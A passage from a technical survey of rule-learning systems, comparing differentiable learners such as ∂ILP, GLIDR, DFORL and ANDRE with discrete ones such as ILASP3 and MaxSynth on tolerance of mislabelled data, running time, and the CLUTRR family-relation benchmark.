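This procedure is exact for definite rules shaped like chains or trees, but it can give a wrong answer when the conditions form a loop. Suppose a rule requires three people who are all married to one another, and the only married couple in the data is Ann and Bob. GLIDR compares two variables at a time, and each time Ann can be matched with Bob and Bob with Ann, so it removes neither from any list. The query succeeds, although no three people satisfy the rule. A conventional prover would try the combinations and find that none works.

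Unlike Neural LP and DRUM, GLIDR must also be trained separately for each target predicate and can only check one complete query at a time. To find Abe's grandchildren, it has to test every person in the data. Generating the test rankings for FB15k-237, a part of Freebase with 14,541 entities, took Johnson and colleagues about 40 hours on four high-end graphics processors. GLIDR cannot apply a learned rule repeatedly. A rule's body may include its head predicate, but GLIDR looks that condition up among the stored facts, so unlike ∂ILP it could not derive that 100 is even by counting up from zero.

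The results are mixed. The table shows mean reciprocal rank, and the last column gives the results for definite rules extracted from GLIDR.

| Dataset | Neural LP | DRUM | GLIDR | GLIDR, extracted rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Kinship | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| UMLS | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| FB15k-237 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.20 | not reported |

The freedom to form graphs made a clear difference only on Kinship, and on the largest dataset GLIDR came last. Its lead over Neural LP is also uncertain, because the table's low scores for Neural LP on Kinship and UMLS come from another research group, and Minervini and colleagues had reported much higher scores on both. Johnson and colleagues emphasise how often GLIDR ranks the correct answer first, which on Family is 93.2% of the time. That figure is hard to reconcile with the mean reciprocal rank of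 0.90, which would be at least 0.932 if both measures came from the same rankings.

To extract a rule, they keep the relations with the most weight in each slot. If several share the weight, they join them with "or". One extracted rule was:

niece(X, Y) ← niece(X, Z), (aunt(Y, X) or uncle(Y, X)), brother(Y, Z)

The rule allows Y to be an aunt but also requires Y to be someone's brother, so in practice it finds only the nieces of uncles. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the model had settled partway between one rule for aunts and another for uncles.

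Choosing too many variables did little harm. When Johnson and colleagues increased the number from two to nine, accuracy rose at first and then levelled off. A user therefore doesn't need to know the right number in advance. By contrast, a template with the wrong shape can make the correct rule impossible to learn.

### DFORL and ANDRE: rules from a table

Another way to avoid templates is to convert the facts into an ordinary table and search for rules there. Gao and colleagues' 2022 system DFOL, the predecessor of DFORL, does this.

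The user chooses how many variables a rule may have. DFOL then lists every condition that combines these variables with the known predicates. With the variables X, Y and Z and the predicates father, parent and grandparent, a rule about grandparent(X, Y) has 17 possible conditions. Each row of the table assigns people to the variables and records which conditions hold.

Suppose Abe is the father of Homer and Herb, and Homer is a parent of Bart. In another family, Adam is the father of Ben, who is a parent of Carl. Four of the rows, with two of the 17 conditions, are:

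| X | Y | Z | father(X, Z) | parent(Z, Y) | Label: grandparent(X, Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abe | Bart | Homer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Abe | Bart | Herb | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Abe | Carl | Homer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Adam | Bart | Homer | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The second and third rows have the same conditions but different labels. Abe is Bart's grandparent whoever Z is, but only Z = Homer links them. Even perfect data can therefore produce contradictory rows. The learner has to find a combination of conditions that always comes with a label of 1, which here is father(X, Z) and parent(Z, Y).

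DFOL represents each rule as a list of weights, one for each condition, that should add up to 1. A rule fires if the weights of the conditions that hold add up to at least 1. For the grandfather rule, the two correct conditions could have weights of 0.5 each, so neither is enough alone. In training, a steep S-shaped curve replaces this threshold so that gradients can pass through. Additional loss terms, which partly replace the templates used in other systems, penalise badly formed rules, such as those that leave X out of the body or mention Z only once.

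To extract rules, DFOL tries a series of cut-offs between 0 and 1 on each list of weights and keeps the conditions whose weights exceed the cut-off. It then runs an exact symbolic check of each resulting rule against the known facts and discards those that are wrong too often, so training only has to produce good candidates. On the small, clean tasks, it kept only rules that were right every time.

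DFOL solved 20 of 22 small tasks and ran out of memory on the other two, husband and uncle, while building the table. The number of rows grows as the number of constants raised to the power of the number of variables. The Countries data have 272 constants, so three variables produce up to 20 million rows and four produce up to 5.5 billion. DFOL also ran out of memory on S3, the hardest version, which requires four variables.

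Gao and colleagues also compared the rules different systems produced on larger data. On Nations, DFOL's rules had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.79, compared with 0.56 for Neural LP and 0.42 for NTPλ, the theorem prover trained together with ComplEx. NTPλ had scored much higher in 2017 because of its soft proofs and probably also because of the faulty evaluation function.

Gao, Inoue and colleagues (2024) introduced DFORL in *A differentiable first-order rule learner for inductive logic programming*. Like DFOL, it requires users to specify only the number of variables, and they report that it works on both small datasets and large knowledge graphs. In a comparison by Sharifi and colleagues, DFORL solved all three versions of Countries, including S3.

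ANDRE, from 2026, uses the table from DFOL but learns from it by choosing one of three options for each condition in a rule: include the condition, include its negation, or leave it out. Ten conditions give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible rule bodies. A softmax gives each option a probability, and training pushes one of the three towards 1. None of the other systems described here learns negated conditions.

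ANDRE also has its own way of calculating "and". ∂ILP multiplies truth values, but products shrink quickly when the values are uncertain. Ten conditions with a truth value of 0.9 each have a product of only 0.35. The minimum would be 0.9, but it sends a gradient to only one condition. ANDRE uses a weighted average that favours small values:

and(b₁, …, b_m) = Σ w_j b_j, where w_j = exp(−20 b_j) / Σ_k exp(−20 b_k)

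For truth values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, this gives 0.82, close to the minimum of 0.8, while the product is 0.65. "Or" works the same way but favours large values. When Sharifi and colleagues replaced both operations with product-based versions, average accuracy on their artificial data fell from 0.92 to 0.76. Those data consisted of uncertain truth values, which they had designed ANDRE to handle, so products may do less damage where all facts are definitely true or false.

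With definite facts, ANDRE and DFORL both solved all ten classic tasks in the comparison. Evans and Grefenstette report that ∂ILP solved the even-numbers task, but Sharifi and colleagues list it as failing, perhaps because they used the larger version with 20 numbers.

ANDRE's mean reciprocal rank was 0.831 on Nations and 0.772 on UMLS, compared with 0.789 and 0.750 for DFORL. The DFORL figures are identical to those published for DFOL in 2022, and the researchers appear to have divided the data differently for ANDRE, so these small differences may not mean much.

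A user reads a rule out of ANDRE by taking the most probable option for each condition and omitting any condition whose probabilities are too evenly spread. The resulting rule can therefore depend on the limit the user sets for how even is too even. Sharifi and colleagues also acknowledge that ANDRE suits fairly simple rules, and that converting relations into a table may lose some of the structure in large knowledge graphs.

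### The systems compared

The NTP is the only system in this table that works backwards from a query, and the only one that learns vectors for the things and predicates in the data.

| System | Direction of inference | What training changes | Rule shapes allowed | Templates | How to read out a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTP | backwards from the query | vectors for predicates, constants and blanks in rules | whatever the template fixes | yes, with every variable in place | replace each vector with the nearest known predicate |
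| ∂ILP | forwards from the facts, several steps | weights on pairs of ready-made rules | two conditions per rule, recursion, invented predicates | yes, but only the number of extra variables and the type of predicate | keep rules with a probability above 0.1 |
| Neural LP, DRUM | along chains of facts from X | a network that sets the weights of relations at each step | chains | no, only a maximum length | recover the chains with the most weight |
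| GLIDR | back and forth between the variables of a rule | weights of relations in each slot | graphs, including branches and loops | no, only a number of variables | keep the relations with the most weight in each slot |
| DFOL, the predecessor of DFORL | one forward step on a table | weights of conditions in each rule | combinations of conditions that link X and Y | no, only a number of variables | try several cut-offs and check the rules against the facts |
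| ANDRE | one forward step on a table | probabilities of including, negating or omitting each condition | combinations of conditions, including negated ones | no, only a list of conditions | take the most probable option if it is clear enough |

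## Wrong labels: differentiable and discrete learners compared

Tolerance of wrong labels was one of the main arguments for making rule learning differentiable. A label is wrong if it marks a false example as true, or the reverse. Evans and Grefenstette wrote that if any examples are mislabelled, traditional ILP systems "will not be able to learn the intended rule". This is true under the strict definition of ILP, which requires the learned rules to entail every positive example and no negative one, but many ILP systems had relaxed those conditions long before 2017.

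The Lego example shows two ways a strict learner can fail. Alice is happy because she builds and enjoys Lego, and Bob, Claire and Dave are not happy. If someone records happy(Dave) as true by mistake, the learner needs rules that cover Alice and Dave but not Bob or Claire. The only candidate rule that covers Dave also covers Claire, so there is no solution. If the mistake is happy(Bob) instead, the rule happy(X) ← lego_builder(X) fits all four labels, and the learner returns this wrong rule without any warning to the user.

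### ∂ILP with swapped labels

∂ILP minimises a loss, so a wrong label slightly raises the loss of the correct rules without ruling them out. Evans and Grefenstette tested this on six of their small tasks. Before training, they flipped the labels of the same proportion of positive and negative examples, chosen at random. These labels stayed wrong throughout training, so the system could not average out the errors.

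The learners were scored by their mean squared error on test data, which is the average squared difference between the predicted truth value and the correct one. If every prediction is 0 or 1, this equals the share of wrong predictions. A learner that always predicted 0.5 would score 0.25.

| Labels swapped | Predecessor | Less-than | Member | Son | Connectedness | Undirected edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
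| 10% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.065 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| 15% | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.171 | 0.030 | 0.005 |
| 20% | 0.117 | 0.005 | 0.013 | 0.171 | 0.079 | 0.007 |
| 30% | 0.425 | 0.071 | 0.034 | 0.400 | 0.250 | 0.032 |
| 50% | 0.686 | 0.486 | 0.174 | 0.483 | 0.483 | 0.302 |
| 90% | 0.727 | 0.753 | 0.182 | 0.504 | 0.833 | 0.499 |

With 5% of the labels swapped, ∂ILP had zero error on all six tasks. Evans and Grefenstette say it still found a perfect answer on five of them at 10%, though only four have an error of 0.000. They call the decline after that graceful, which fits less-than, member and undirected edge, but on predecessor the error jumped from 0.007 at 15% to 0.279 at 25%. By 30%, ∂ILP did worse on predecessor and son than a constant answer of 0.5 would.

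The noise test favoured ∂ILP because it used six tasks that ∂ILP had solved from every random start on clean data. It did not include tasks such as Fizz, where nine starts in ten failed even with correct labels. Evans and Grefenstette also say that a traditional system's error rises sharply after a single wrong label, but they did not run such a system on the same data.

∂ILP probably tolerates wrong labels partly because its rules contain no constants, so it can't memorise a single mislabelled pair of numbers. A rule that fits the wrong label will usually change the answers for many other pairs too, most of which are labelled correctly. A discrete learner with similarly restricted rules would have the same protection.

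### Uncertain inputs

In Evans and Grefenstette's tests with handwritten digits, the labels were correct but the input facts were uncertain. In one of the ten tasks, ∂ILP had to learn whether the digit in an image was even. The image network might give a probability of 0.8 that the digit is 2, and 0.1 each for 4 and 5. ∂ILP takes these numbers as the truth values of image(2), image(4) and image(5). One of the rules it learned was:

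target ← image(X), pred1(X)

Here target means that the image shows an even number, and pred1 is an invented predicate that came to mean "even". For the digit 2, one step of inference gives 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.

A standard discrete learner needs definite facts. A user could give it only the network's most probable digit for each image, but this would discard the network's confidence and turn every misread digit into an error in the data. ∂ILP cannot correct misread digits either. The network read 98% of digits correctly, so it read both digits of a pair correctly about 96% of the time, which Evans and Grefenstette took as the best result they could expect on pairs.

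In these tests, Evans and Grefenstette told the system that each image shows exactly one digit. In a further experiment, ∂ILP had to learn which symbol goes with which digit. When the task was to recognise predecessors, it matched each digit n with the symbol 9 − n and used the successor relation. Its answers were right, but anyone who read the rule without knowing that the symbols were reversed would misunderstand it.

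### How older discrete systems handle noise

Progol (1995) and Aleph (2001) build a program one rule at a time. In *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures*, Wahlig (2021) describes how Progol picks a positive example that the program doesn't yet cover, writes the most specific rule that entails it, and then generalizes that rule. A noise parameter limits how many negative examples the rule may cover. Aleph instead scores candidate rules, and the user can choose a score that allows some errors.

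These systems need careful tuning and have trouble with recursive rules. Metagol and Popper are better at recursion, but in their standard forms they keep the strict conditions. Evans and Grefenstette's claim therefore holds for Metagol, which they compared with ∂ILP on clean data, but not for ILP as a whole. A later version of Metagol learns from random subsets of the examples and tests each program on the rest, although the user has to estimate the noise level.

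### Penalties in ILASP3

ILASP3 replaces the strict conditions with a price for breaking them. Law, Russo and Broda (2018), in *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples*, give each example a penalty and define the score of a program as:

score = length of the program + penalties of all examples it gets wrong

Given enough time, ILASP3 is certain to find a program with the lowest score. The user does not have to know how many labels are wrong. The program must classify any example with an infinite penalty correctly, which is useful when someone has checked the label. Programs can also contain exceptions, such as "a bird flies unless it is abnormal", which ∂ILP cannot express.

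In one experiment, ILASP3 had to learn which small graphs are Hamiltonian, meaning that some closed route visits every node exactly once. Its average accuracy was well over 90% with 20% of the labels wrong, but it needed more examples than with 5% wrong. In another, it learned travellers' preferences from pairs of journeys. Accuracy was above 90% with 20% of the comparisons wrong and just under 80% with 40% wrong.

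Law and colleagues added the 40% test as a check on the experiment. If accuracy had stayed high at every noise level, the allowed rules would probably have been too restricted to express a wrong answer. The same check is useful for any test of noise tolerance, because a learner that can only produce good rules will look robust.

Penalties also matter when one kind of example is rare. A dataset about people meeting in a video had 24,530 pairs of consecutive moments, and the group of people meeting changed in only 22 of them. With a penalty of 1 per example, ignoring all 22 would have added only 22 to the total penalty, and Law and colleagues expected ILASP3 to learn no rules. They raised the penalty for these examples to 100 and compared ILASP3 with OLED, a system that updates its rules as it reads the examples. ILASP3 had an F1 score of 0.842 and took 576 seconds, while OLED scored 0.792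 and took 107 seconds.

### From Popper to MaxSynth

Popper generates a program, tests it and uses the result to rule out others. If a program entails a negative example, every more general program does too, so Popper discards them all. This saves a lot of work when the labels are correct, but one wrong label can eliminate the correct program. For example, if grandparent(Abe, Bart) is mislabeled as a negative example, Popper rejects every program that contains the correct grandparent rule.

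Wahlig's version of Popper, Noisy Popper, discards a program only if its size or a comparison with other programs shows that it can't be the best. It generalised better from noisy data than Popper did, but was slower. Wahlig also lists ILASP among the systems that cannot learn from noisy data, although ILASP3 had been doing so since 2018.

MaxSynth, which Hocquette, Niskanen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Learning MDL Logic Programs From Noisy Data*, develops the same approach further. It minimises:

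cost = atoms in the program + false positives + false negatives

A false positive is a negative example that the program entails, and a false negative is a positive example that it does not entail. The formula is a simple version of the minimum description length principle, which selects the shortest description of the data, made up of the rules and a list of their exceptions.

MaxSynth also uses the cost to decide which programs to skip. Suppose a program covers four positive examples. A more specific version can cover at most four, so if it has five or more atoms, including it would raise the total cost, and MaxSynth doesn't have to test it. After finding useful small programs, MaxSynth gives them to a solver that picks the combination with the lowest total cost.

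### When two errors cost less than six atoms

Hocquette and colleagues report a case in which this cost function leads to the wrong choice. The task was to learn a rule of a simple game called minimal decay, and all the labels were correct. MaxSynth and Popper found different programs:

| Program | Atoms | Training errors | Cost | Accuracy on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, from MaxSynth | 5 | 2 | 7 | 75% |
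| Long, from Popper | 11 | 0 | 11 | 100% |

The short program fails to cover two positive examples. The long one covers them but needs six more atoms, so MaxSynth selects the short program. This would have been the right decision if those two labels had been wrong, but they were correct, and MaxSynth treated part of the real rule as noise.

The result depends on how heavily errors are weighted. If each error added w to a program's score instead of 1, the short program would score 5 + 2w and the long one would still score 11. They tie at w = 3, and above that the long program has the lower score and wins. More data can have the same effect. With four times as many examples of the same kind, and each error again adding 1, the short program would miss about eight and score about 13.

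A real exception usually follows a pattern, so one extra rule can cover all its examples, however many there are. Random wrong labels have no common pattern, so a program that fits them all needs more and more rules as the data grows. With enough data, a penalty on program length can therefore separate real exceptions from random wrong labels.

With very little data, MaxSynth may learn nothing. The correct Lego rule has three atoms, counting its head, and covers one positive example. An empty program has no atoms and misses that example, so its total of atoms and errors is 1, while the correct rule's total is 3. MaxSynth picks the lower total, so it would return the empty program even though all the labels are right.

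### MaxSynth on noisy data

Hocquette and colleagues compared MaxSynth with Popper and Aleph on games, list programs, drug design and word meanings. They swapped 10% or 20% of the training labels on the tasks where they controlled the noise. The table shows accuracy on new examples for four of these tasks. A system that returned no rules would score 50%.

| Task | Labels swapped | MaxSynth | Popper | Aleph |
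|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock, paper, scissors | 0% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | 10% | 100 | 63 | 73 |
| | 20% | 100 | 59 | 50 |
| Evens, a recursive list task | 0% | 100 | 100 | 57 |
| | 10% | 100 | 52 | 52 |
| | 20% | 100 | 51 | 51 |
| Zendo, a rule-guessing game | 0% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | 10% | 100 | 64 | 65 |
| | 20% | 100 | 58 | 60 |
| Minimal decay | 0% | 75 | 100 | 100 |
| | 10% | 65 | 76 | 85 |
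| | 20% | 58 | 68 | 73 |

Popper's accuracy collapsed on the first three tasks, as Evans and Grefenstette had predicted for strict learners. MaxSynth's did not. With 30% of the labels swapped, MaxSynth was still over 90% accurate on rock, paper, scissors, while the other two systems were below 55%. Across all 42 tasks and noise levels, MaxSynth was significantly more accurate than Popper on 25 and significantly less accurate on 4.

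Aleph's poor results may partly reflect its settings. Hocquette and colleagues used its default score, which ignores rule length, and acknowledge that tuning could have helped. On the four tasks with real data about Alzheimer's drugs, where nobody knows how many labels are wrong, MaxSynth's accuracy was only 63% to 76%. Aleph beat it on one, with 83% against 74%.

### Counting in bits

MaxSynth weights every atom and every error equally. Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length*, use a more exact measure, the length of a coded message containing the rules and then the examples. They prefer the rules that make the whole message shortest. A choice with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so more likely choices take fewer bits.

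In their illustration, the possible examples are the numbers 0 to 9. The target f is true of 2 and 5 and false of 3, and the learner considers the rule f(X) ← prime(X). All three numbers are prime, so the rule gets two right and one wrong. The message has these parts:

| Part of the message | Bits |
|---|---|
| The predicate prime, which occurs in 4 of the 16 background facts | 2.0 |
| Two probabilities for how reliable the rule is | 6.5 |
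| The number of examples that the rule covers | 3.6 |
| Which three of the four primes are the examples | 2.0 |
| The labels, given that the rule is right with probability 0.88 | 3.4 |
| Total | 17.5 |

The three labels have a probability of 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.093, so encoding them takes 3.4 bits. The wrong label accounts for about 3.1 of those bits. An error therefore takes more bits to encode when the rule is otherwise reliable than when it is often wrong.

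The fourth part penalises rules that cover too much. A rule that made f true of all ten numbers would leave 120 ways to choose the three examples, so identifying the choice would take 6.9 bits instead of 2. MaxSynth's cost has no comparable penalty, so if all the training examples are positive, it favours a program that makes everything true, which has no errors and very few atoms.

Sharma and colleagues found no significant difference between the more exact measure and MaxSynth's cost function, either with 10% to 50% noise or on the Alzheimer's data. They suggest that their prior assumptions about the accuracy of rules were too optimistic. The noise was also milder than the percentages suggest, because they gave the selected examples new labels at random. If both labels were equally likely, about half of those examples kept the correct label, so "50% noise" would leave about 25% of all labels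 wrong.

The advantage appeared when the training data was small or unbalanced. With a single training example, accuracy was 6.8 percentage points higher. An approximate version of the measure scored 25.9 points higher than MaxSynth's cost function with only negative examples, and 9.2 points higher with only positive ones. Most of these tests chose the best of 10,000 random programs for each task, so they compare the two cost functions rather than two practical learners.

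A larger comparison shows that the best cost function depends on the problem. In *An Empirical Comparison of Cost Functions in Inductive Logic Programming*, Hocquette and Cropper (2026) ran Popper with seven cost functions on more than 1,000 tasks from 25 domains. They let every search finish, so stopping too early could not explain a bad result. The two best cost functions overall were the number of training errors alone and MaxSynth's sum of errors and size. The sum did poorly with few positive examples, as in the Lego case.

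The good result for errors alone is relevant to ∂ILP, whose loss also has no term for program length and whose templates limit the length instead. Hocquette and Cropper's tasks also fix in advance what rules may look like, and such limits may be much of the reason a learner avoids fitting noise.

### ILASP3 against ∂ILP

Law and colleagues tested Evans and Grefenstette's claim. They ran ILASP3 on five of the six noisy datasets, using training and test data that Evans and Grefenstette supplied, and compared the results with ∂ILP's published errors. They did not run it on the sixth, son, on which ∂ILP had made the most errors at 10% and 20% noise.

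The comparison is informative but not exact. The two systems describe the allowed rules in different ways, so they did not search the same set of programs. Law and colleagues also weighted the examples to balance the two classes:

- penalty for a missed positive example = 100 × share of negative examples
- penalty for a wrongly covered negative example = 100 × share of positive examples

With 20 positive and 80 negative examples, the penalty is 80 for each missed positive and 20 for each covered negative, so missing every positive example adds the same total penalty, 1,600, as covering every negative one. An extra atom adds only 1, so ILASP3 would add up to 19 atoms to exclude a single wrongly covered negative example, and up to 79 to cover a single missed positive one. Program length therefore did little to stop it from fitting wrong labels. If it resisted them, the limits on its rules were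 probably the main reason, as with ∂ILP.

With up to 40% of the labels swapped, ILASP3's errors were similar to ∂ILP's on most of the tasks. This refutes the claim that ILP systems cannot learn from mislabelled data, but does not show that either approach is better at these noise levels.

With more than 50% of the labels wrong, ILASP3 had much higher errors than ∂ILP on some tasks, in some cases close to 100%. On member, ∂ILP's error stayed around 0.2 even with 90% of the labels swapped. Law and colleagues reject the conclusion that ∂ILP was far more robust here, because when most labels are wrong, they support the opposite of the intended rule. When most of the labels for less-than were wrong, ILASP3 learned "greater than or equal to", which is the best account of the data it received. Law and colleagues argue that an ideal learner would have almost no error up to about 50% noise and almost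 100% error beyond it.

They suspect that ∂ILP's low error on member has a simpler cause. To learn "is not a member of this list", a system needs negation, which ∂ILP doesn't have. A learner that can't express the wrong answer may look robust for that reason alone. Evans and Grefenstette themselves noted that if every label for even numbers is swapped, ∂ILP will learn a clear rule for odd numbers. Results with more than 50% of the labels wrong are therefore a poor measure of noise tolerance for either system.

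### Backward chaining when rules have exceptions

For the neural theorem prover (NTP), the closest evidence comes from tests with exceptions to rules. In their tests with planted rules, de Jong and Sha varied how often a rule's head was true when its body was, from 100% down to 70%. They did not swap any labels, but an exception to a rule affects training in much the same way as a wrong label. The table shows rule recall for rules with one-argument predicates. The improved version is the one that sends gradients to the best two proofs of each type.

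| Rule holds | Original, 1 condition | Improved, 1 condition | Original, 2 conditions | Improved, 2 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 0.36 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| 80% | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.82 |
| 70% | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.34 |

The original prover lost almost half of its recall on one-condition rules when one case in ten was an exception. On two-condition rules, its recall was already at or near zero without exceptions. The improved version performed well as long as at least 80% of cases followed the rule, but dropped sharply below that. Small differences in the table may be due to chance, since the original prover's recall on one-condition rules without exceptions was 0.62 here and 0.48 in the main experiment.

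The loss function helps to explain the decline. Suppose a proof through the rule has the score s, and the rule holds in a share p of the cases that come up in training. Each true case pulls the vectors in the proof's worst match together with a strength of 1. Each exception pushes them apart with a strength of s / (1 − s), which is how a false label came to be 4.5 times as strong as a true one at a score of 0.82. The two forces balance when:

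p = (1 − p) × s / (1 − s), which gives s = p

A rule that holds 70% of the time tends towards a score of about 0.7. In these data, each predicate was true of about half the constants, so even a proof from an unrelated predicate would be right about half the time and could settle near 0.5. The gap between the right proof and an irrelevant one is therefore about 0.5 with a perfect rule, but only about 0.2 with a 70% rule. This calculation leaves out the details of how examples are sampled during training, but it shows why the correct rule becomes harder to pick out.

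De Jong and Sha did not run a discrete learner on these data. Cornelio and Thost compared differentiable and discrete learners, but the NTP's rules were just as poor on their datasets without defects, so their test provides little evidence about noise.

### Noise tests of the newer differentiable learners

The newer differentiable learners that do not use backward chaining have also been tested on noisy data. Johnson and colleagues report that GLIDR, which learns rules shaped like graphs, is highly robust to noise in its training data. Sharifi and colleagues tested ANDRE, which learns from a table of truth values, with both clean and wrong labels. They compared it with DFORL, another differentiable learner, so the test does not show whether ANDRE tolerates wrong labels better than ILASP3 or MaxSynth.

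### Running time and scale

Noise makes the search harder for discrete systems, because they can no longer reject a program after one mistake. The effect on MaxSynth varied by task. On one Zendo task, its average learning time rose from 13 seconds with clean labels to 77 with 10% swapped and 100 with 20%. On rock, paper, scissors, it rose only from 50 to 66 seconds.

MaxSynth would be much slower without its rules for skipping programs. On minimal decay with 10% noise, it tested 136 programs in 2 seconds with those rules, and 21,025 programs in 109 seconds when Hocquette and colleagues switched them off. On clean data, it was often at least as fast as Popper, so a user who is unsure whether the labels are right loses little time by allowing for errors.

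MaxSynth can also return the best program it has found if it runs out of time. On one Alzheimer's task, it found the best program in 13 seconds and took another 48 seconds to prove that no better one existed. For most of the list programs and one word-meaning task, it reached the 20-minute limit before it could prove this.

ILASP3 is slower on large problems. It took 15 to 27 minutes to learn from 500 examples in a task that involved splitting sentences into phrases. It also lists every allowed rule before it starts, which restricts how many conditions and predicates a user can include. FastLAS, a later system from the same research group, avoids this by generating a smaller set of rules that still contains a best solution.

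∂ILP has the same limitation and also uses a lot of memory. Hocquette and colleagues left it out of their comparison because generating every rule was infeasible on their datasets, many of which also have predicates with three or more arguments. The 24-hour limit in ∂ILP's comparison with Metagol applied to different problems on a different machine, so it can't be compared with MaxSynth's running times, which are in seconds. The published tests do show that MaxSynth has learned from noisy data on problems too large for ∂ILP.

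## Comparison with sequence models

A rule about grandparents works the same way in a family of five as in one of five hundred, whereas a sequence model may have learned patterns that hold only for inputs about as long as its training examples. CLUTRR, Sinha and colleagues' 2019 benchmark, tests for this difference by training models on short chains of family relations and evaluating them on long ones. In 2020, the conditional theorem prover (CTP) did better on CLUTRR than the sequence models of the time, but language models have improved a great deal since.

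### How CLUTRR works

Each problem is a short story about a family and a question asking how two of its members are related. A program generates the family tree and picks random names, and crowd workers wrote the sentences. The story links the two people by a chain of stated relations but doesn't state the answer, which is one of about twenty relations, such as aunt or grandson. Training stories have two to four links, or two or three in another version, and test stories have up to ten.

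*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) gives an example with five links. Stella is Kenneth's wife, Gregory is Stella's son, Jim is Gregory's son, Adrian is Jim's brother, and Juan is Adrian's brother. The question is what relation Juan is to Kenneth. Three rules are enough to answer it:

- son(X, Y) ← son(X, Z), wife(Z, Y)
- grandson(X, Y) ← son(X, Z), son(Z, Y)
- grandson(X, Y) ← brother(X, Z), grandson(Z, Y)

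| Known so far | Next link | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| wife(Stella, Kenneth) | son(Gregory, Stella) | son(Gregory, Kenneth) |
| son(Gregory, Kenneth) | son(Jim, Gregory) | grandson(Jim, Kenneth) |
| grandson(Jim, Kenneth) | brother(Adrian, Jim) | grandson(Adrian, Kenneth) |
| grandson(Adrian, Kenneth) | brother(Juan, Adrian) | grandson(Juan, Kenneth) |

The first rule ignores stepchildren, as CLUTRR does. Each rule combines only two relations, so a learner can find all three rules in stories with two links. A story with ten links takes nine steps, each applying one rule. The original neural theorem prover never applies a rule twice in one proof, so it would need two copies of the rule used in the last two steps of the table.

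### The comparison of 2020

Minervini and colleagues compared the three versions of the CTP, which generates a few rules for each goal, with six kinds of sequence model. Every model received labelled relations instead of text, so none of them had to read a story. For the sequence models, the researchers wrote out each family graph as a list of triples such as "Gregory, son, Stella". The six models were:

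- a plain recurrent network (RNN), an LSTM, and a GRU, which is a simpler relative of the LSTM
- two convolutional networks (CNNs), which look for patterns in short stretches of the list
- an attention network with an LSTM layer on top, so the comparison did not include a transformer in today's sense

A network's settings, such as vector size, can determine how well it handles long inputs. The researchers therefore tuned each baseline twice, once for accuracy on graphs with three links and once on graphs with nine. The second tuning favours the baselines because it uses information about long chains that would not normally be available for a model trained on short ones. The researchers ran every experiment with ten random starts and tested whether the differences from the linear version of the CTP were statistically significant.

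After training on chains of two and three links, the baselines were usually still accurate on chains of four or five. Their accuracy dropped quickly on longer chains, however the researchers tuned them. *Improved Logical Reasoning of Language Models via Differentiable Symbolic Programming* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2023), a later comparison, lists the CTP at 95.6% on chains of four to ten links after the same training. A graph attention network, which is designed for graphs instead of sequences, scored 39.1%.

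The LSTM was surprisingly accurate in every experiment, unlike the RNN and the GRU. On graphs with nine links, the accuracy gap between the CTP and every baseline except the LSTM was significant at the 0.0001 level. The gap between the CTP and the LSTM was significant only at the 0.01 level, and the evidence for it was even weaker on smaller graphs. Weaker significance doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gap, because it could also result from the LSTM's accuracy varying a lot between runs.

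An LSTM could in principle solve such a chain by storing only the relation found so far and updating it with each new link, as in the table above. This would work for chains of any length if the facts were presented in order. But a GRU could do the same, so this does not explain why only the LSTM did well.

CLUTRR is now close to solved when the relations are labelled. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) describes a differentiable module that learned exactly the benchmark's 62 rules in each of six runs and answered all 826 test stories with five to ten links correctly. It missed nine short stories, in which CLUTRR's rules lead to two different answers. The result is somewhat optimistic because Mohsenvand had scored four earlier versions on the test stories before settling on the design. Some of those versions had learned extra, wrong rules, and their scores ranged from 6.7% to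 98.8%.

### Language models that read, rules that reason

The CTP cannot take a story's text as input, which Minervini and colleagues named as an open problem. DSR-LM, by Zhang, Huang and colleagues, uses a language model, RoBERTa, to process the text one to three sentences at a time. For every pair of names, RoBERTa outputs a probability for each of the 20 relations and for "none". A differentiable rule module then combines these probabilities into an answer.

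All of the module's rules have the same shape as the grandfather rule. With 20 relations, there are 20³ = 8,000 such rules, each with its own weight. The starting weights came from a language model's completions of phrases like "one's brother's daughter is their", where the right answer is "niece". Training then adjusted the weights and the reader using only the final answers for 10,000 short stories. A second loss term penalised contradictions, such as reading A as B's father without also reading B as A's son or daughter.

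DSR-LM answered 61.0% of the test stories correctly. RoBERTa alone reached 34.5%, and a version of GPT-3 trained on the task reached 34.3%. Without the penalty for contradictions, DSR-LM's accuracy fell to 51.5%.

Using 92 handwritten rules raised accuracy only to 61.3%, so the learned rules were not the main limit on the model's accuracy. Of the 92 learned rules with the highest weights, 70 matched the handwritten ones. Some rules are default assumptions that do not always hold. Under one of the top ten, for example, the aunt of someone's daughter is that person's sister, although she could be a sister-in-law.

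Most errors came from the reader, which identified 84.7% of single relations correctly and in one case labeled two people at a father-daughter dance as husband and wife. If each link needs one correct reading and errors are independent, the chance of reading a whole chain correctly is about 72% with two links and 19% with ten. Accuracy would then fall as chains get longer, even if the rules were perfect.

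Mohsenvand's module can also work from text, using an unchanged language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to read the relations. The language model named 88.6% of the stated relations correctly, but also named a relation for 31% of the pairs that the story did not connect. When the module treated all these readings as definite facts, the errors spread and accuracy was 34.6%, hardly better than the language model's 33.3% when reasoning on its own.

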